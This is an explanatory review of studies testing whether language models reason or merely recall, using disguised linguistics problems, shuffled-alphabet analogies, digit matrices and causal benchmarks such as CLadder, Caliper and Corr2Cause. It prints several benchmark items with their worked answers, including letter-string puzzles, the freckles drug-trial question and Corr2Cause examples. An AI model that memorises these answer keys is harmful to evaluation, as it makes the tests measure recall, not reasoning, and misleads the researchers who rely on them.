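*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, and changes the spelling of each language while keeping its grammar. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the grammar and translates new phrases. A model that already knows the language can skip this reasoning. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right, in some cases by simply translating into Welsh.

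To prevent this, the researchers replaced letters throughout each problem but kept the relationships needed to solve it. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. Randomly swapping vowels would destroy this pattern, so they have to be replaced in pairs. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the disguised problems could still be solved with the same steps.

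The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised ones, with 48% overall, 81% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Its score drops to 29% if each problem is graded by the model's worst result across the disguised versions, so its success depended partly on which letters it saw.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Khouja and colleagues also measured how the disguise affected people. They randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy problems. The unfamiliar spelling lowered people's scores by 5.7 points and reasoning models' scores on the same problems by 5.8 points. There is no such comparison for the hard problems.

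The models' knowledge of the languages seems to explain much of their drop in scores. Scores fell by 57 to 59 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian problems, and among the harder problems they generally fell further for languages with more speakers. Memory of published answers is a less likely explanation, because models showed a similar drop on five problems that had not yet appeared online. The researchers also suspected that the disguise might split words into unhelpful tokens, but making Aya-23-35B read one character at a time did not help. That model scored below 9% even on the original problems, so it could not have shown much of an effect.

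The drop therefore means something different here than in base nine. A model that reasons well and knows Italian will lose points when the disguise makes its Italian useless, even if its reasoning is unaffected. The score on the disguised problems is a better guide to its reasoning than the size of the drop.

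## Letter-string analogies with a changed alphabet

Letter-string analogies require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, so researchers can change that order without making a solver's knowledge of a language useless. Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 outperformed university students on these puzzles. When two teams changed the alphabet, the models' scores fell, while people's mostly held steady. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles depended on counting, which language models do badly.

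### One puzzle, step by step

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, put the letters in this random order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In one of their puzzles, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver must say what k w b f becomes.

| Step | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare q a h v with q a h m | Only the last letter changes | Analogy |
| Find v and m in the list | m is two places after v (v, g, m) | Lookup and counting |
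| Choose a rule | "Move the last letter two places on" | Analogy |
| Match k w b f to q a h v | f plays the part of v | Analogy |
| Apply the rule to f | t is two places after f (f, z, t) | Lookup and counting |

The answer is k w b t. The rule "write m at the end" also fits the example and would give k w b m, but the researchers count only the more abstract rule as correct. If the step were one letter, the solver would only have to find a letter's neighbour in a printed list. No version requires knowing that v is the 16th letter.

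### GPT-3 and 121 students

Hodel and West tested text-davinci-003, the model used in the original study, and 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington. Each student solved six original puzzles, six with two-letter steps in the ordinary alphabet, and six with two-letter steps in the shuffled one.

In the shuffled alphabet, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change: extending the sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, and replacing a letter that does not belong. On the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, it scored about as well as in the original study. The students did about equally well in all three settings. Before testing the students, Hodel and West had shown the puzzles to the original study's first author, who expected people to find them much harder too.

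Hodel and West conclude that GPT-3 did well on the ordinary alphabet because its training data probably contained such puzzles. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 worked out some of the rules for the shuffled alphabet puzzles but failed to find the letters it needed. The two kinds of change it could still handle, removing a repeated letter and sorting a string, only involve deleting or rearranging letters that are already there, while the other four require finding a new letter in the shuffled list.

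Their comprehension check can't separate these explanations. They gave GPT-3 puzzles with the shuffled alphabet and one-letter steps, and reported that it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one kind of change. That shows some ability to use the new alphabet, but the check consisted of analogies, so a wrong answer could come from trouble with the new alphabet or with analogies.

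Hodel and West used the students to check that the puzzles were fair, and they warn against drawing further conclusions from the comparison. They point out that adults would probably do better than children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason by analogy.

### From two moved letters to symbols

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied how much the alphabet differed from the usual one. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and also built two alphabets entirely from symbols. Their puzzles used only one-letter steps, so they required less counting than Hodel and West's. They recruited 136 people online, who solved 14 puzzles each.

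Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level from the ordinary alphabet to the symbols. The models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell sharply again with symbols. On the ordinary alphabet, the GPT models had scored about 60%, according to Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*

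The averages favor the models because symbol puzzles made up 14% of the people's answers but only 2% of each model's. However, people already outscored the models on the ordinary alphabet, unlike in the original study, partly because these participants did better than the UCLA students. The fall in the models' scores is therefore stronger evidence of a narrow ability than the gap between models and people.

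Scoring only one answer as correct also marks some good reasoning as wrong. Lewis and Mitchell sorted a sample of the errors by hand and found that 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If the samples are typical, accepting such answers would raise people's accuracy to about 85% and GPT-4's to about 57%, so the gap would hardly change. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also made errors that people rarely made, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt.

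Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use the new alphabets by asking them which letter came before or after a given one. The table shows the models' accuracy on pairs in which at least one letter had moved, and on symbols.

| Question and model | 2 moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, GPT-3 | 82% | 76% | 85% | 84% | 100% |
| Next letter, GPT-3.5 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
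| Next letter, GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous letter, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 72% | 92% | 87% | 94% |
| Previous letter, GPT-4 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4 almost always found the correct neighbouring letter in each of these alphabets, so difficulty with that step does not obviously explain its failures. GPT-3.5 did worst on the alphabets closest to the usual one. It may have used the ordinary order instead, much as models treated "+" as addition in programs where it meant subtraction.

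But the check tests only part of how a solver must use the alphabet in a puzzle. In the check, the solver names the neighbour of a given letter, as it would when applying a rule. To discover the rule, the solver must also work out how two given letters are related.

### GPT-4 with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the new puzzles added an extra demand, because a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the shuffled alphabet, which requires precise counting. To test this, they gave Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, without telling it to use code or that positions mattered.

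In the worked puzzle, GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position in the changed alphabet. Because the program counted from zero, q a h v became 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m became 12, 13, 14, 17. The last number had risen by two, so GPT-4 wrote a second program to apply the same change to k w b f and answered k w b t.

The model solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. Its success rate varied greatly with the kind of change, according to the researchers' list of errors.

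| Change | One-letter steps, out of 10 | Two-letter steps, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that does not belong | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

This was not significantly different from people's scores. One group of 99 people worked on puzzles with one-letter steps, and another group of 97 worked on puzzles with two-letter steps. However, GPT-4 was tested on 120 puzzles, so its overall score of 58% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. People did clearly worse with two-letter steps, whereas Hodel and West's students had scored about the same with both, possibly because they had seen an extra example in the shuffled alphabet, while the practice puzzle here used the ordinary one.

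The figures differ slightly in the journal version (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025). There, GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, and the version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to use it. The improvement therefore came from running code, not from some other difference between the two versions. A chain of thought without code helped GPT-4 a little but left it well below people.

Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places in either direction. It was right 10.8% of the time, while guessing among the five possible distances would give about 20%. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the question involves no analogy. It also shows how GPT-4 could pass Lewis and Mitchell's check by naming the letter after v, yet be unable to say reliably how far v was from m, which the puzzles required.

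The nine failures at extending a sequence by a two-letter step support the same conclusion. In those puzzles, GPT-4 wrongly assumed that the step was one letter instead of running code to measure it. It did run code to measure the step in the only such puzzle it solved. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a study of smaller models, found a similar weakness even with the ordinary alphabet.

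A 2026 study tested a Gemma model on puzzles in which the first letter moves one step back. After two solved examples, the model got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time.

Contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success with code. Hodel and West's puzzles were already public when OpenAI trained this version, but GPT-4 scored almost the same when Webb and colleagues tested it with a new shuffled alphabet.

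### Does the code do part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the claim that solving the puzzles requires knowing the letters' positions in the alphabet. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, which is what the altered puzzles were meant to test. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string puzzles to avoid arithmetic, so that a solver would never need to know, for example, that t comes eleven letters after i.

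Webb and colleagues accept that people do not write code to solve such puzzles, but they consider it human-like to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which psychologists call re-representation. GPT-4 also chose to do this itself. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, lists re-representation among the abilities that the GPT models seemed to lack on changed alphabets. Whether the models have this ability may therefore depend on whether the code counts as part of the solver.

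GPT-4 itself treated the order of the list as relevant, matched the two strings and carried the rule over from one to the other. But besides counting, the code did part of the analogy, because a solver using the shuffled alphabet has to discover how v and m are related. Once the code has converted the letters to 15 and 17, the relation is plain, and the puzzle resembles the number series common in training data. The altered alphabet was supposed to prevent that kind of familiarity.

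The experiment shows that GPT-4 with a code interpreter can solve many of these puzzles, and that much of its trouble was with relating letters to each other. It doesn't show that the rest of its analogical reasoning was intact. The scores for different kinds of change only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4 did very well on puzzles that can be solved by adding or subtracting a number, but solved none of the 20 in which it had to replace a letter that did not belong. However, 16 of those 20 errors followed a valid alternative rule, so they are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

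### Harder letter strings

Lewis and Mitchell's second study also used puzzles with what the original researchers called generalisations, such as a longer new string or one that runs backwards. The table shows the average scores across the ordinary and changed alphabets.

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
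| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by the time the symbol alphabets were tested, so the model's score for one generalisation excludes them and is not directly comparable with the others in that row. Nobody solved symbol puzzles with two or three generalisations.

People's accuracy held steady across alphabets only on easy puzzles. On puzzles that required one generalisation, their accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet. A changed alphabet distinguishes people from these models most clearly when the analogy is simple, which is also when the task is mostly finding the right letter.

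### Digit matrices

Counting can't explain the results on the Digit Matrices, grids of numbers in which the solver fills an empty cell. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols. They tested 301 people as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
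| Empty cell moved | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

When the empty cell was moved, GPT-4 went from leading by about 10 points to trailing by 29, although the rules and arithmetic behind the grids stayed the same. GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine test grids. GPT-3.5 did so in six of the nine, so some of its errors may have come from misreading the layout.

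One possible explanation is that language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and when the empty cell comes last, the answer is the next piece of text. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this. If it is right, the original format suited language models unusually well, and this explains part of GPT-3's lead over students in the first study.

Symbols made almost no difference in the grids, although they had hurt the models badly in letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell left out grids in which the numbers rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. To solve the remaining grids, a solver only has to notice which items are the same and where they recur. This suggests that the models struggled with the unfamiliar order in the letter strings rather than with the unfamiliar symbols themselves.

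### Story analogies

Results on the story analogies were more mixed. Lewis and Mitchell used the 18 most difficult comparisons from the original study, in which the solver reads one story and chooses which of two others has the same pattern of causes. In one comparison, the first story is about a mule that finds some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the non-matching story, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides they are probably boring.

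GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the matching story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. The original study's data contained a similar difference, with 16 correct choices in the first order and 11 in the second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. GPT-4 still scored higher overall, at 86%, and it chose correctly in both orders for 13 of the 18 stories. The order of the stories therefore biased GPT-4's choices, but that bias does not account for a good deal of its success.

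Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the matching story often followed the first one sentence by sentence, which could serve as a shortcut. When they rewrote the matching stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was five answers out of 36, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 relied on the resemblance more than people did.

These results all concern OpenAI's older models. A 2025 version of the study is titled *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which limits its claim to GPT models.

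### Children and newer models

Stevenson and colleagues extended the test to other companies' models and to children. They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024 the same five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
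| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children are a useful comparison because they did no better than most of the models on the Latin alphabet, yet their scores did not drop when the alphabet changed. The models had some advantages. They saw a worked example that the people did not, and their earlier answers stayed in the prompt so they could learn from one alphabet to the next. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to 10 tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought.

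They also asked the models to name the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one, which helps to separate failures of lookup from failures of analogy. Llama did badly with symbols on both tasks, so poor lookup may explain much of its failure. Claude named neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%. Trouble finding letters therefore does not fully explain Claude's drop, although the lookup test was small and, like Lewis and Mitchell's, did not cover how two given letters were related.

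None of these studies tested reasoning models on a changed alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell left that for future work, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites their scores for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results on related tests are mixed. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models scored between 83% and 91% on questions that require analogies but don't change the alphabet. *A2RBench* (2026), a collection of abstract puzzles that includes versions with remapped symbols, was much harder. On a subset of 108 puzzles, GPT-5 scored 38% and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23%. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens, so the difference may reflect how long each model reasoned.

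A model that can write out the shuffled alphabet and check each step should find these letter strings much easier than GPT-4 did when it had to answer immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on short programs with swapped symbols makes this more plausible, so the 2024 scores probably understate what current models can do. A new test would also need to record the rule behind each answer. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) found that accuracy alone can substantially overestimate a model's abstract reasoning on text.

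## Causal questions with the familiar names removed

A model may have memorised far more about causes than about the alphabet, because so many texts state what causes what. Researchers have therefore replaced the familiar names in causal questions with placeholders such as "X1" or invented words such as "zory", just as they shuffled the alphabet in analogy tests.

### Three levels of causal question

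Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose theory of causation most of these studies use, divides causal questions into three levels. An association question is about what goes together, such as how often headaches go away in people who have taken an aspirin. An intervention question is about the effect of an action, such as whether Anna's headache will go away if she takes an aspirin now. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened otherwise. If Anna took nothing and still has a headache, for example, we can ask whether it would have gone away if she had taken an aspirin. The aspirin example is adapted from Jin's *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024).

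The association between a treatment and an outcome can differ from the treatment's effect. If people with the worst headaches are the most likely to take aspirin, those who take it may recover less often than those who don't, even though it helps. Pearl writes the association as P(Y | X) and the effect of the intervention as P(Y | do(X)), where do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, so its usual causes no longer influence it.

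Observations alone generally cannot show what an intervention would do. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a study that found a strong correlation (0.79) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Wealth could explain both, but the correlation would look the same if chocolate produced laureates. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs an experiment or prior assumptions about the causes. Researchers often write such assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

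### Naming the cause without the data

The main positive claim comes from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than statistical methods at identifying which of two variables causes the other. It used the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature. Statisticians had built the collection to test programs that infer causal direction from measurements, but the language models were given only the variables' names. Guessing would give the right cause in 50% of the pairs. According to results reproduced by Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-3 named it in 80%, GPT-3.5 in 89% and GPT-4 in 96%.

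The statistical programs were given only numerical data, while the language models had only the meanings of the variables' names to go on. Language models seem to rely on the names even when they also have the data. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares their scores on nine datasets with and without the numerical data. On average, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.69 out of 1 with the data and 0.70 without, and GPT-4 scored 0.61 with the data and 0.68 without.

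To check for contamination, Kıcıman and colleagues also gave the models part of the Tübingen dataset and asked them to complete it. The models reproduced enough of it to show that it had been in their training data. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the models can work out causes, though the result doesn't prove that they recalled each answer.

Zečević and colleagues also object that nobody guarantees the official answers are correct. One pair consists of the week in which a measurement took place and the protein content of cows' milk, and they consider a high score on such items meaningless. The example is weaker than they suggest, because milk cannot change the date, so a solver could find the right direction by elimination without remembering anything about cows. Knowing the variables' names can therefore help a solver do some reasoning as well as recall.

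### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models are at best "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and inferring the relationship from the data, with suitable assumptions, or by reading it in Wikipedia. A language model can learn it only from text, but that text includes the conclusions of people who inferred it from data. The model can learn that questions about altitude and temperature tend to appear with statements that one affects the other, and so give the right answer without a causal model of the atmosphere.

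The researchers call this a correlation of causal facts. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced its training error. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because they would have to identify where the facts in the training data came from and show that reciting them was the best strategy in training, and they consider neither feasible. They could only test whether models give the answers that recitation would produce.

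Zečević and colleagues got mixed results. GPT-3 and two other early models often got the causes wrong in six small datasets with known causal graphs, and changing the wording from "Are X and Y causally related?" to "Does X cause Y?" could change the answer. They conclude that if these models are parrots, they are "underwhelming ones". Such poor recall isn't strong evidence for the conjecture that the models repeat causal facts from their training data, though it doesn't show that they reason either.

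Some of the researchers' other questions could not be answered by recalling facts about familiar things. For example, they asked whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly, and all 20 after seeing worked examples. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly without examples. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, though it missed one of five about melting poles and rising seas. The researchers note that GPT-4 may have seen an earlier version of their questions, and that worked examples allow a model to copy a pattern. But applying a general pattern to new names, even a copied one, takes more than repeating a fact about altitude.

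Kasetty and colleagues tested a harder step, using random letters as variable names. If A causes both B and C, and an experimenter sets B by hand, A still affects C but no longer affects B, because the experimenter has replaced B's usual cause. On questions like this, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 93% and 100%, and GPT-3.5 between 36% and 87%, depending on the causal graph and on which variable the experimenter set. Models got credit only if they also answered correctly about the graph before the intervention.

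The researchers then used names from the Tübingen pairs, so that some interventions cut a link the models had probably learned in training. A model that was only reciting should keep answering as if the link were intact. The GPT models did about as well with these names as with random letters, which is evidence against recitation alone. However, each of these comparisons used only 15 sets of names, and no graph had more than three variables.

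### How to tell recall from inference

If a question states everything needed to answer it, a solver that reasons from the stated facts should do equally well whether a variable is called "smoking", "X1" or "zory". A solver that relies on recall should drop to chance with invented names, and below chance when the names are familiar but the stated facts contradict common knowledge. Real solvers may fall in between, since familiar content helps people reason too.

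Placeholders can also expose memorisation directly. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses descriptions of variables to help find their causal graph. In one check, the researchers removed the descriptions from a well-known industrial dataset and left only the names X1, X2 and so on. Nothing can be inferred from those names, so if the system still produced something close to the published graph, it would probably have memorised it.

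Many causal tests do not separate causal reasoning from recall of causal facts. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024), which covers 39 datasets and tasks, concludes that a significant proportion of them test for "causal parrots", models that repeat causal facts from their training data.

Recall can still be useful. A scientist estimating a drug's effect has to decide beforehand which other factors might matter, and usually does so from memory or the literature. Zečević and colleagues suggest that language models could supply a rough first causal graph in the same way, or point out variables that nobody measured. They define understanding as learning from measurements rather than from text, but by that standard most people don't understand why mountains are cold, because they didn't learn it from measurements. In practice, recall doesn't help with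 a new drug, and a model can repeat a false statement as readily as a true one.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering Pearl's three levels. A program picks a causal graph with three or four variables, assigns probabilities, computes the answer and turns everything into English. Each question includes a description of the graph, whereas in Corr2Cause, a related dataset, the solver must infer causes from stated correlations.

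One question concerns patients in a drug trial, some of whom do not follow their instructions. An unmeasured factor may affect both who takes the drugs and who has freckles, so comparing people who took the drugs with people who didn't could mislead. The question gives these figures:

| | Not assigned the drugs | Assigned the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Took all assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |
| Had freckles | 30% | 29% |

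The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles. In the graph, assignment to the drugs affects freckles only by changing who takes them. Assignment raises the share of people who take the drugs by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by 1 point. Dividing the second change by the first (−0.01 / 0.41) gives an estimated effect of about −0.024, a drop of 2.4 points in the chance of freckles, so the answer is "no".

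To test whether models were relying on recall, Jin and colleagues wrote some stories that fit common sense, some that violate it and some with invented words. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 62.3% on the stories that fit common sense, 60.5% on those that violate it and 63.1% on those with invented words. Half of all answers are "yes", so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 did not do much better than that, but familiar names gave it almost no advantage.

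It struggled most to choose the right method. Jin and colleagues raised its overall score from 62% to 70% with a prompt that led it through six steps. In these steps, it identified the variables and arrows almost perfectly and made few arithmetic errors, but derived the right formula only about half the time. The questions are also hard for people. One expert answered 82% of a sample of 50 correctly.

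### Caliper

In *Caliper* (June 2026), Yu and Zhou reached a different conclusion with another set of models. They replaced the variable names in 1,500 CLadder questions with X1, X2 and so on, a change designed to leave the graph, the probabilities and the right answer the same. They tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine larger open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy of the five small models.

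| Level | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

All five models did worse on the intervention questions with placeholders, which would happen by chance one time in 32. For the nine larger models, Yu and Zhou report CLadder results only on intervention questions. These models' average score fell from 64.2% to 57.5%, and eight of the nine did worse. Size made little difference, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, dropped 10.2 points.

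Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders don't simply make every question harder, because scores on association questions didn't drop. But the small models were already guessing on those questions, so their scores had no room to fall. A second check has the same problem. The researchers replaced CLadder's invented words with placeholders and found no drop, but with the invented words, two of the five models had given nearly the same answer to every question and the other three had scored near chance.

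The replacement also damaged some questions. One original question gives how often an alarm rings for people who do and do not drink coffee, then asks whether drinking coffee makes ringing more likely. The new version keeps "drink coffee" in the statements but asks, "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" A solver has to guess that "X2" means "drinking". The new version of the freckles question, as printed, replaces freckles with X3 but then asks about X2. If the model saw that version, the original answer no longer applied.

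Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but don't think it is the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because the drop was largest for topics on which people hold strong causal beliefs. Accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. This is reasonable evidence that names mattered, although the models' results varied a lot within topics. However, the three questions they print involve freckles, coffee and having a sister, all on Jin's list of variables for stories that violate common sense, so they are not good examples of familiar causal facts.

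They also tested the models on two datasets of everyday causal questions, CRASS and e-CARE, with every noun replaced. The nine larger models lost 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. These bigger drops are weaker evidence about reasoning, because the questions come with no graph or probabilities. Even a perfect reasoner would lose points, since the nouns carry much of the information needed to answer.

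### Whether prompting repaired the drop

Yu and Zhou tried three other prompts with the small models on the intervention questions. In one, they told the models to list the graph, state the intervention and then work out the answer. This reduced the drop in accuracy with placeholders from 7.0 points to 3.8, but mainly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 62.6% to 57.2%. On the placeholder questions, two models did better with this prompt and three did worse.

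Putting five solved questions in the prompt cut the drop to 1.4 points, again largely because scores on the original questions fell. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, reaching 72.2% with placeholders, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without examples. Like GPT-4 when shown solved sums in base nine, it seems to have had more of the necessary ability than its first answers showed.

The third prompt was based on the steps that had helped GPT-4 on CLadder. With it, 48% of the replies contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou allowed only 256 tokens per reply, which may have cut many of them off, so this is a poor test of whether reasoning helps.

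DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions when placeholders replaced the familiar names. That was about half the average loss of the nine larger models. About a fifth of its replies had no usable answer. Its smaller loss suggests that the placeholders mattered less when a model could work through the question, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

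### Leading closed models

Yu and Zhou tested no closed models, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions. Reasoning models often scored above 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 93%. Sol's score is far above GPT-4's 62% and above the 82% scored by Jin's expert, though the expert answered a different and much smaller set of questions.

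Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because new questions from the same program follow the same patterns. Many intervention questions give the probability of an outcome without the treatment and then the probability with it. A solver can often get the answer by comparing those two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This shortcut works for the freckles question, where the second number is lower. It fails for a similar CLadder question about having a sister and low cholesterol. With assignment, the probability of low cholesterol rises from 71% to 76%, but the probability of having a sister falls from 48% to 8%. The estimated effect of having a sister on low cholesterol is therefore 0.05 / −0.40, or −0.125, and the answer is "no".

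The researchers tested how well such regularities could predict the answers by training a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions. It scored 87%. They also trained four open language models on CLadder questions. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, but all exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may also have been trained on its questions.

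The researchers then removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. This should have left too little information to determine the correct answer, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use shortcuts. The models may instead have inferred the missing graph, because CLadder's program supplies the probabilities that the correct formula needs, and the choice of probabilities hints at the graph. Someone who saw only the figures for the drug trial could guess that assignment matters because it changes who takes the drugs.

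Their comparison with CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similarly worded causal questions, is harder to explain this way. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than random guessing on CounterBench. A model with a general method should have kept some of its advantage over guessing, whether or not the variables had familiar names.

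## Inferring causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test that, unlike CLadder, does not describe the causal graph. The model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and must judge whether a causal claim necessarily follows. The variables are letters, so remembering facts about smoking or vaccines does not help, and there are no familiar names to remove, as there were in Caliper.

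### Why C must be the common effect

One of the shortest questions describes a "closed system" of three variables. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, so knowing A doesn't help predict B. The claim is that A directly causes C.

An arrow between A and B would make them correlate, so there can't be one. A's correlation with C therefore can't run through B, so an arrow must join A and C. By the same argument, an arrow must join B and C, which leaves four possible graphs.

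| Graph | Meaning | Would A and B correlate? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | A affects B through C | Yes |
| A ← C ← B | B affects A through C | Yes |
| A ← C → B | C is a common cause | Yes |
| A → C ← B | C is a common effect | No |

Only the last graph fits, so C is a common effect of A and B, and the claim is true. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write a story version in which A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. If both habits cause obesity and neither affects the other, each helps you predict obesity, but knowing how much junk food people eat doesn't help you predict how much television they watch.

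Suppose instead that A and B correlate but are independent given C, meaning that once you know C, also knowing A doesn't help you predict B. Then the first three graphs in the table would fit. A directly causes C in only one of them, so the answer would be "no", because a claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the stated facts.

The deduction also assumes that there are no hidden causes, like the wealth that might explain why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, and no loops, in which a variable ends up causing itself. A third assumption, called faithfulness, is that every independence comes from the shape of the graph and not from a coincidence. Without it, C might cause both A and B, while A also affected B directly and exactly cancelled the correlation that C produced, so that A and B looked independent.

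The questions include the closed-system assumption but not faithfulness, so a solver has to know or guess this convention. Even the closed system is easy to overlook. In another of GPT-4's stories, ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool attendance, and the claim is that sales directly affect attendance. The right answer is "no", because attendance could equally affect sales. GPT-4's explanation was hot weather, which makes sense in real life but is impossible in a closed system of two variables.

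### How the researchers made the questions

A program generated all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and grouped those that imply the same correlations and independences, which gave 2,376 groups. For each pair of variables in a group, it wrote six kinds of claim: direct causation in each direction, indirect causation in each direction, a common cause, and a common effect. It marked as true only the claims that held in every graph in the group.

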